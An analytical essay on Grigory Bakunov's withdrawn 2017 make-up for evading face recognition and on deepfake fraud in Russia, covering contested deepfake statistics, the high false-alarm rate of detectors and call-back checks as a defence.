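# Grigory Bakunov on deepfakes, synthetic media and trust in information

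## Who Bakunov is, and the face-recognition make-up he withdrew

Grigory Bakunov is a Russian technologist who comments on technology for Russian-speaking audiences. In summer 2017, when he was director of technology distribution at Yandex, which runs Russia's best-known search engine, he described a side project in which he used an algorithm to help design make-up that kept cameras from recognising the wearer. He then chose not to release it. Searches found no dated statement by him about deepfakes, voice cloning or how to detect them, so this project is his closest known link to the subject of faked media.

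His job title and most of his known words on the project come from East-West Digital News' *Top Yandex engineer develops anti-facial recognition techology*, which quotes his post on Telegram, a messaging service many Russian commentators use to address the public. He has also spoken at conferences, and ForkLog's *Yandex Technology Distribution Executive Praises the Blockchain Technology* covers a December talk from his time at the company. The phrase "internet of things" annoyed him because he considered a lightbulb that he controls over WiFi to be just a lightbulb on the internet. He calculated that if a flat holds up to ten thousand objects and a block holds a thousand flats, one building has ten million devices to connect, and he said nobody was even trying to solve that problem. He was much less sceptical about blockchain, the technology under bitcoin, in which many computers jointly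 keep a ledger. He expected it to start carrying data inside AI systems within a year, which did not happen, so quotations from him on fast-moving subjects should probably be read with their dates in mind.

Little is documented about what he did after leaving Yandex. He may be the "Bobuk" who co-hosts Radio-T, a Russian technology podcast, but this is unconfirmed because Apple Podcasts lists the hosts only by nickname.

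### Deepfakes and the terms around them

Synthetic media means images, sound, video or text that a generative model has produced or altered, whether or not anybody means to deceive, such as a picture of a street that never existed. A deepfake is synthetic video, image or sound that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. Voice cloning means generating new speech in a particular person's voice from recordings of that person. *How to Film Bruce Willis in His Absence*, a write-up by HSE University in Moscow of a round table on fake news, describes both harmless and harmful uses: film-makers can recreate stars of the past, and fraudsters can replace a real call with faked audio.

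A deepfake is different from real footage with a false caption, although people often call both "fakes". In the deepfake described in Detector Media's *Deepfake Dmytro Kuleba had a provocative conversation with an American senator*, an unknown person used the likeness of Dmytro Kuleba, Ukraine's former foreign minister, on a Zoom call with US senator Benjamin Cardin. The caller asked the senator loaded questions, including whether he supported launching long-range missiles at Russia. If the same person had instead posted an old, real interview with Kuleba under a new date, only the caption would have been false. Software that looks for traces of a generative model would find none, and somebody would have to work out when and where the interview took place.

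### The 2017 project

Bakunov's make-up belongs to neither category because it targeted face recognition, software that identifies a person by comparing measurements of a face with stored ones.

By 2017 people in Moscow had encountered face recognition in two forms. One was FindFace, an app that the Moscow startup NTechLab launched in 2015. It let anyone photograph a stranger and find that person's page on VKontakte, the leading Russian social network. Meduza's *The end of privacy* (2016) reported that people had used it for art projects and to bully women who appeared in pornography, and that its neural network could help identify anyone in any photo or video. According to Henni and Kozlov's *Eastern Europe A Hotbed For Facial Recognition Tech*, most users wanted dates, the police used the app to identify criminals, and some men used it to harass young women. Henni and Kozlov present Bakunov's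 project as an antidote.

The other form was the city's own cameras. Moscow began its face-recognition trials in 2017, according to The Moscow Times (2019). The reason Bakunov gave for starting applies to both forms. He wrote that different people use these systems for different purposes and that "it's impossible to move around Moscow avoiding cameras".

In outline, face-recognition software first has to find a face in the picture. It then reduces the face to a list of numbers, so that two photographs of the same person give lists that are close together. If the distance between a new list and a stored one is below a set threshold, the software reports a match. To avoid a match, a person has to push the distance above the threshold.

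ict.az's *The colleague of "Yandex" came up with a makeup deceiving the algorithms* (2017) gives the most detail on the method. The team used a genetic algorithm, a kind of search that borrows from natural selection: it keeps a pool of candidates, scores them, drops the worst and makes new ones by mixing and randomly changing the rest. Bakunov's version started from a photograph of the person and looked for a new image on a principle of "anti-similarity", so presumably a candidate scored well for being unlike the original. A make-up artist then turned the chosen image into a plan and painted it on a model's face.

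Bakunov said that the algorithm was easy and came together very fast, and that the make-up could "trick smart cameras with just a few facial lines". The idea is plausible, and later research (below) supports the general principle, but the only evidence that his make-up worked seems to be his own word. The accounts of his project omit any test results, including the number of faces, the name of the recogniser and the success rate. Nor are the retellings independent confirmation. East-West Digital News took its story from Russia Beyond The Headlines, and Henni and Kozlov reuse the same quotations, although they attribute one of them to a media interview rather than to Telegram. The Moscow Times' *Moscow Activists Protest Widespread Facial Recognition With Face Paint* (2020) states without qualification that the pattern blocked recognition algorithms, and links to a *Novaya Gazeta* report of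 18 July 2017.

Bakunov withdrew the make-up because it could also deceive banks and the police. "The chance that someone might use it for nefarious purposes was too high," he said, according to East-West Digital News. ict.az reports that he also attributed the decision to his conscience.

The worry about the police is easy to understand. They compare faces in the street with a watchlist, so a wanted man who matches nobody on it can walk past. The worry about banks is more puzzling. A bank checks whether a customer's face matches the one on file, so a thief who matches nobody fails the check. To get into the account he would need to match its owner, which is a different and generally harder trick. This was already possible in 2017. East-West Digital News mentions glasses from Carnegie Mellon University that made recognition software identify the wearer as someone else. Perhaps Bakunov thought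 his search could be adapted to do this, or perhaps he had in mind known fraudsters whom a bank's cameras are set to recognise. He doesn't say which in his published remarks. The difference matters because make-up that only hides people is much less dangerous than make-up that lets them pass for others.

Either way, the project was about hiding a real face, not faking one. A video of someone wearing Bakunov's make-up is genuine, and any human viewer can see a person with lines painted on their face; only the software gets it wrong. A deepfake is a false recording that misleads the people watching it. So the make-up and his reasons for dropping it are not evidence of his views on deepfakes. He could consistently think that camera-proof make-up should stay unreleased and that voice-cloning tools should be open to all, or the opposite.

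### Was withholding it the right call?

When Bakunov withdrew the make-up in 2017, people arguably lost little protection from the state's cameras. The Moscow Times (2020) reports that Moscow's face-recognition network grew from 1,500 cameras in 2017 to more than 100,000 by February 2020. Its uses changed too. Human Rights Watch's *Russia Broad Facial Recognition Use Undermines Rights* (2021) describes police using the system against people who had taken part in protests and against passers-by. Officers stopped some of them days after a protest, or even before one, because their names were on a list of repeat participants in unsanctioned protests. In April 2021 the authorities used it to identify and prosecute people who had protested peacefully.

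Bakunov could not have considered arrests that had not happened yet. But Meduza had written about the prospect of total surveillance a full year before his post, and he already thought the cameras were unavoidable.

Meanwhile, the industry kept improving face recognition. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Paid pennies to train tools of repression* (2024) found that Toloka, a gig-work platform owned by Yandex's Dutch arm, had since at least 2019 hosted tasks in which workers trained face-recognition algorithms. The company Bakunov worked for therefore contributed to the technology his make-up was meant to thwart, though the finding does not concern him personally.

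The make-up could also have helped criminals evade the cameras. Moscow's government said its face-recognition trials had caught more than 200 wanted criminals in under two years. This is the city's own figure, and it comes without a count of the innocent people the cameras flagged. Even if it is accurate, make-up would have prevented only those catches in which the wanted person knew about the cameras, wore the make-up, and wasn't stopped by someone who found it odd.

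The last condition is serious. Communications of the ACM, a computing society's magazine, put the question to two American computer vision researchers, John Magee and Erik Learned-Miller. Both said that bold make-up draws attention to the wearer. Learned-Miller compared the look to a mime artist's. He also pointed out that a surveillance system may also use phone and bank-card data, and perhaps the person's hair, so hiding the face weakens the system but doesn't stop it.

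On 9 February 2020, members of Sledui ("Follow"), an activist group led by the artist Katrin Nenasheva, walked through Moscow in asymmetric face paint to protest against the cameras. The police arrested them within minutes. The arrests are a poor test of whether the paint fooled any software, because officers don't need software to notice a group of people with painted faces. But they do suggest that Bakunov's service would have given protesters less protection than it seemed to promise. Sledui says on its own page that the make-up is primarily a symbol and that it does not matter whether it works.

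If conspicuousness makes the make-up less useful, it does so somewhat more for honest people than for criminals. Someone who wants privacy from cameras has to wear the lines every day, on the way to work and in the shops, while a criminal needs them to work once, for a few seconds, maybe in front of a machine with nobody nearby. This seems to be the best argument for Bakunov's decision, because the people with the most reason to put up with the inconvenience were the ones he least wanted to help. But a determined robber also had alternatives. According to The Moscow Times, a journalist spent a week in public in 2018 wearing a hyper-realistic mask of another man's face.

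*CV Dazzle*, a project similar to Bakunov's by the artist Adam Harvey, began in 2010 as a master's thesis at New York University. It uses hair and make-up to break up a face so that the software fails at its first step, detecting that a face is there. Harvey says the original approach would need a redesign for newer algorithms, and in 2020 he produced new looks aimed at neural networks.

Later published research went further than anything known of Bakunov's project. In 2021 Nitzan Guetta and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel described using an algorithm to plan natural-looking make-up, which avoids the mime-artist problem. Communications of the ACM reports that a two-camera system recognised a person in 47.57% of frames without make-up, 33.73% with random make-up and 1.22% with the planned make-up. Guetta said the team intended to share its code with other researchers, but thought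 the method might not become common because such natural-looking make-up is hard to produce.

Even a per-frame identification rate of 1.22% makes the make-up look more effective than it is, because a camera takes many frames of anyone who walks past it. If each frame were an independent chance, a hundred frames would give about a 71% probability of at least one correct identification. The true figure could be much lower, because real frames are not independent and an operator may demand several matches before acting.

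Withholding the technique probably did very little to keep it from criminals. The idea was already public, Bakunov called his own version easy, and his post told everyone that it could be done. Holding back the finished service still had some value, because many people who could never write such an algorithm could have ordered a pattern from a website. But release might have given privacy-seekers and criminals only a short advantage before face recognition improved. Magee describes how, once a make-up attack is known, developers can train the recogniser on examples of it so that the make-up stops working.

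On balance, his refusal to sell it looks defensible, mainly because the benefit he gave up was small and would not have lasted. A refusal would be harder to defend for make-up like Guetta's, which people can wear without anyone noticing.

Learned-Miller would rather not rely on make-up. He expects an arms race between those who want to recognise people and those who don't want to be recognised, and thinks it easier to control by law what is allowed. He and others have proposed a US federal office to regulate face recognition, modelled on the agency that approves drugs. That plan is reasonable for a country whose government might adopt it. In Russia, Human Rights Watch was still asking the government in 2021 to stop expanding the system "without minimal safeguards in place", and losing even a flawed private defence matters more there.

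## Deepfake fraud, disinformation and the limits of detection

No statement by Bakunov on deepfakes is known, but he may have made one. The searches that paired his name with the subject were only in Russian and did not cover his Telegram channel. The evidence here comes from other people and can be compared with his remarks if any turn up. Much of it comes from companies that sell security software or from bodies close to the Russian state, so the source of each figure matters.

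### The Russian counts

Several Russian outlets reported in October 2026 that the number of deepfakes in the country had grown more than tenfold. The figure comes from VisionLabs, which sells computer-vision software. According to ComNews' *Поймали в нейросети* (2026), a reprint of an Izvestia article, VisionLabs' chief executive Dmitry Markov gave totals of 84 unique deepfakes in 2024, 627 in 2025 and about 900 by September 2026. The headline growth of 10.7 times in two and a half years is 900 divided by 84. Markov added that criminals use each deepfake many times, which results in tens of thousands of attacks a year.

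It is unclear how VisionLabs arrived at these numbers. In the VisionLabs presentation *Профессиональная проверка фактов vs автоматизированные решения*, Deshkina defines a deepfake as any content generated by a neural network. Russia would surely have far more than 900 deepfakes by that definition, so Markov must have meant something narrower. Izvestia describes a unique deepfake as a case in which an attacker creates a realistic digital double of a person for a particular purpose, but this does not explain how the company finds such cases or who decides whether two videos are the same fake.

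It is also unclear what period the 900 covers. If VisionLabs means the deepfakes found in roughly the first eight months of 2026, the annual rate has about doubled since 2025. If 900 is a running total since the start of 2024, only about 190 were new in 2026, and the annual rate has fallen steeply. The first reading seems more likely because the other two figures are annual. But then the 10.7 figure compares eight months with twelve, so it understates the growth.

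The two earlier figures also appear in Dialog Regions' *Опыт противодействия АНО "Диалог Регионы" генеративному контенту* (2026), a set of slides from a state-backed non-profit that monitors Russian media and social networks for false stories. The slides list 24 deepfakes in 2023, 84 in 2024 and 627 in 2025. Two organisations counting separately would be unlikely to get exactly the same numbers two years running. Presumably one took the numbers from the other or they share a database, so the two series should count as one piece of evidence. Repetition in the press adds no further evidence. Merkel (2026) first published the VisionLabs story, in *Поймали в нейросети*, on a website that receives money from Russia's Ministry of Digital Development, and the state broadcaster's news site retold it the same day.

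The number of deepfakes that Dialog Regions found each quarter began to rise in mid-2024, from 5 in the second quarter to 46 in the third. The organisation found 68, 93, 178 and 288 in the four quarters of 2025. Some of the increase is probably due to better searching. Dialog Regions trained the models in its detector, Zefir, more than 70 times over two years, and an improving detector finds more fakes even if nobody makes more of them.

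The figures also depend on what the organisation looks for. The jump in 2024 coincided with Ukraine's incursion into the Kursk region, and the example on the slides is a fake in which a Kursk resident sharply criticises the authorities on state television. A body that works with the government has much more reason to look for fakes that embarrass the government than for fakes that help it.

Recent disinformation of this kind has often impersonated regional governors. In September 2026 a fake video showed Ilya Seredyuk, governor of the Kemerovo region, announcing a sharp rise in food prices because of a higher sales tax. Another showed the governor of Smolensk, Vasily Anokhin, urging foreign airlines that fly through Russian airspace to take care of their crews. Both men hold well-known offices, and both fakes were about things people already worry about, which presumably helped them spread.

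Neither series measures fraud. In Dialog Regions' breakdown of its 2025 deepfakes by technique, 81% used face-swapping, lip-syncing (which changes the mouth to fit new words) or both, 17% came from diffusion models, which can generate a whole clip from a written prompt, and 2% laid generated sound over genuine video. These categories add up to 100%, and none covers phone calls in a cloned voice. The 627 therefore appear to be videos, many of them political, and to exclude scam calls.

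Figures that do concern fraud are vaguer. The Bank of Russia reported a 2.5-fold rise in fraud involving deepfakes over a year, according to PLUSworld's undated *Deepfakes in the criminals' arsenal. How will Russia respond?* The Interior Ministry recorded 1.8 million crimes in 2025, of which 690,000 involved internet fraud, according to *«Регуляторный топор» против фейков* (Ferenets, 2026), an article for a banking magazine. The fraud figure includes ordinary phishing as well as deepfakes. Ferenets also cites a survey of 39 business representatives by MTS AI and the consultancy B1, in which 21% of companies, or about eight, had suffered a deepfake attack.

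Other growth figures differ even more. Stanislav Kuznetsov, deputy chairman of the state-controlled bank Sberbank, told the business daily Vedomosti that the number of deepfakes had grown 26-fold in about a year and a half (*Количество дипфейков в России выросло в 26 раз с начала 2025 года*, 2026). Yet NIA Nizhny Novgorod's *Россияне стали чаще сталкиваться с дипфейками* (2026) reports that, according to Dialog Regions, people encountered deepfakes on the Russian internet only 9% more often than a year earlier, with one in three seeing them on social networks at least weekly.

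These figures can all be true, because the number of distinct fakes can grow very quickly while most of the new ones reach hardly anybody. But it would be a mistake to quote any of the figures as "the growth of deepfakes" without saying what grew.

It is much easier to believe that there has been growth, because the tools have become so cheap. *Дипфейки для обмана пользователей мошенниками стали массовыми* (CNews, 2026) reports that the cost of making a deepfake has fallen a hundredfold. Anastasia Osipova, an analyst at the security company Positive Technologies, told Izvestia that even a poor fake used to require powerful hardware, programming skills and long adjustment, whereas a ready-made app now produces one free in a few minutes. Popular voice-cloning apps need between 3 and 30 seconds of speech, and she said the quality of the recording matters more than its length. The Interior Ministry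 gives a similar estimate of 10 to 30 seconds, so anyone who has posted a video of themselves talking has probably published enough speech to clone their voice.

### What the frauds look like

The most common use of a cloned voice is to call a bank's customer, pretend to be a relative in trouble and ask for money. Fraudsters can get larger sums by imitating a boss. According to Ferenets, criminals in 2020 imitated the voice of a manager at a bank in the United Arab Emirates and persuaded staff to transfer $35 million.

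Altered photographs can deceive a bank's software as well as its staff. A 34-year-old man in Amsterdam collected passport scans from people who wanted to rent his flat. He used AI to alter photographs of himself, either adjusting his eyes, nose and mouth to match the passport photos or copying features from those photos onto his own. The results passed the banks' selfie checks, and he opened 46 accounts in other people's names. His method relied on matching a particular person, which Bakunov's make-up, as far as anyone has described it, was not meant to do. Border officers, rather than a detector, caught him in late 2025, when a random check turned up a suspicious number of bank cards.

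### Can people tell?

In 2025 MWS AI, the artificial intelligence arm of the Russian telecoms group MTS, showed 1,600 adults ten photographs, four of which a neural network had generated. According to Ferenets, more than 60% of participants failed to tell the fakes from the real pictures, and 81% accepted one of the fakes as real.

The first result is hard to interpret without the pass mark. If participants had to get all ten pictures right, someone guessing at random would pass about once in a thousand tries, so a pass rate of nearly 40% would be impressive. If six right answers were enough, 38% of people would pass by guessing, and the participants would have done no better than chance. The 81% is easier to understand, but it describes a single picture, presumably the most convincing of the four.

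MWS AI also has an interest in the answer, because it sells AI products to businesses. The test used still photographs, so it has little direct bearing on voices or video. But people in an experiment like this can take their time and usually know that some of the pictures are fake, while someone who hears a daughter crying on the phone has neither advantage. It seems safe to assume that many people will not notice a good fake, though the experiment can't be used to estimate how many.

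### Why most alarms would be false

The Interior Ministry wants deepfake detectors in messengers and social networks, and lightweight ones on smartphones. Because almost every call is genuine, even a low false-positive rate could produce many false alarms.

If 100 of a hypothetical million calls were fake, a detector that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls would catch 95 fakes and miss 5. It would also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 genuine calls. Of its 10,094 alarms, 95 would be correct, or 0.94%.

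If *p* is the share of calls that are fake, *s* the share of fakes that the detector catches and *f* the share of genuine calls that it flags, then the share of alarms that are correct is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is tiny, that share depends mainly on *f*. Raising *s* from 95% to 100% would add five correct alarms but leave the 9,999 false ones. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could flag at most about one genuine call in 10,500.

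At these rates, a person who receives ten calls a day would get a false alarm about every ten days and a real deepfake about once in three years. By the time the real one came, they would have dismissed roughly a hundred warnings and would be unlikely to take the next one seriously.

If two detectors of the same quality had to agree before raising an alarm, and their mistakes were independent, they would flag about 100 genuine calls and 90 fakes, so nearly half the alarms would be right. But their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a bad line or a heavy cold could easily make the same genuine voice look synthetic to both.

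The result is very different where fakes are common. If journalists send a detector 1,000 suspicious videos and 300 are fake, the same software raises 285 correct alarms and 7 false ones. Zefir's work is closer to this case. It also searches for duplicates and original sources, so it can expose a doctored clip by finding the original. Dialog Regions promises a check in under five minutes, which is fast enough for a video on a social network but too slow for a phone call. The organisation gives no error rates for Zefir, so outsiders cannot calculate how many of its alarms would be false.

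Any error rate would also go out of date. Dialog Regions found no deepfakes from diffusion models in 2024, but a year later they made up 17% of the total. Its tasks for 2026 include better detection of wholly synthetic content and updates to cope with new generators. The organisation has a detector to promote, but its slides end with a warning that detection technology will become critically less effective unless, among other things, people get better at checking facts themselves.

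An alarm that is right 1% of the time still has some use. In the example, a flagged call is 94 times more likely to be fake than a call picked at random. That might justify a prompt to take a simple precaution, but not blocking the call.

### Calling back

A simple precaution is a call-back check, which means ending the suspicious call and contacting the supposed caller through a number or channel already known to be theirs.

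*When Your Clone Calls* (Šlerka, 2026) describes a call that Sharon Brightwell, an American, received in July 2025. Her phone displayed her daughter's number and the voice sounded like her daughter's, but both were faked. Callers can often fake the number a phone displays, so it is no better proof of identity than the voice. But faking the number on an incoming call does not by itself redirect calls made to that number. If Brightwell had hung up and dialled it, her daughter's own phone should have rung.

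The quality of a fake voice doesn't affect a call-back, because the call-back tests whether the caller controls the real person's phone. A detector or a worried parent has to judge the recording, and each new generator makes that harder.

The check fails when the fraudster controls the channel. If a thief has taken over the daughter's messenger account, a call back through that messenger reaches the thief, who can answer in the cloned voice. A call to her phone number also reaches the thief if he has persuaded a mobile operator to move the number to a new SIM card. Calling back through a different channel from the one used for the request helps, unless the thief controls both. The check also fails if people call a number that the suspicious caller gave them.

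Sometimes the real person doesn't answer, and fraudsters can prepare for that by saying that the phone is broken or that the police have taken it. A family can agree on a code word for such cases, as security specialists advise in *В России растет количество мошенничеств с использованием цифровых дипфейков* (Kunitsyna, 2026). No recording of somebody's voice will contain a word they have never said in public. However, the code word offers little protection if the family agreed on it in a chat that the thief is now reading.

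Perhaps the most common failure will be that nobody makes the call-back. The crying voice is meant to stop the victim from pausing, and an employee may not dare to hang up on a director. A bank can deal with the second problem by requiring a call-back before every large transfer, whoever asks for it, so that the employee doesn't have to challenge a director or recognise a fake voice.

### Relying on institutions

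Gavin Wilde, who studies information warfare at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, would extend this approach. In *Pyrite or Panic?*, Wilde (2025) accepts that deepfakes have become easier to produce and harder to tell from genuine recordings, but argues that institutional backstops are better and could be improved.

The evidence on fraud mostly supports Bakunov. A rule about transfers still works when a new voice generator comes out, but a detector may not. The Amsterdam case also supports him, since the banks relied on software that compared pictures to verify identity, and it failed 46 times. Institutions deserve little credit in that case, though, because the border check was random.

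Even the digital alternatives tend to need an institution. Platforms could label genuine content instead of detecting fakes, and Ferenets reports that Russia's parliament leans towards labelling content that people made without AI. Somebody would then have to verify that a recording deserves its label, and viewers would have to trust that verifier.

Wilde's proposal is most vulnerable in its reliance on trust, because institutions can lie. When the fake video of Seredyuk appeared, the regional government's press service declared it a forgery and said there was no shortage of food. Anokhin denounced the fake video of him on his own channel in Max, a Russian messenger. Both denials were presumably true. But a governor who had said something disastrous on camera would have reason to issue the same denial, and a resident who relies on the governor's office to identify fakes could not tell a true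 denial from a false one.

A state may also benefit from deepfakes. *Deepfakes as Digital Propaganda* (Bronovytska, 2024) examines Russia's use of deepfakes in the war in Ukraine to manipulate public perception and advance strategic disinformation. The people targeted can hardly rely on Russian institutions to separate true from false.

This objection is a strong reason not to rely on any single institution, especially in countries where the government can silence the others, but it is a weak argument for detectors. Zefir belongs to a state-backed organisation and its error rates are secret, so a citizen who distrusts the governor's press office has no better reason to trust the governor's side when it cites Zefir. Wilde's approach seems right for banks, which can write their own rules and often lose money when those rules fail. For political video, it works only as well as the newsrooms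 and courts that are free to contradict the government.
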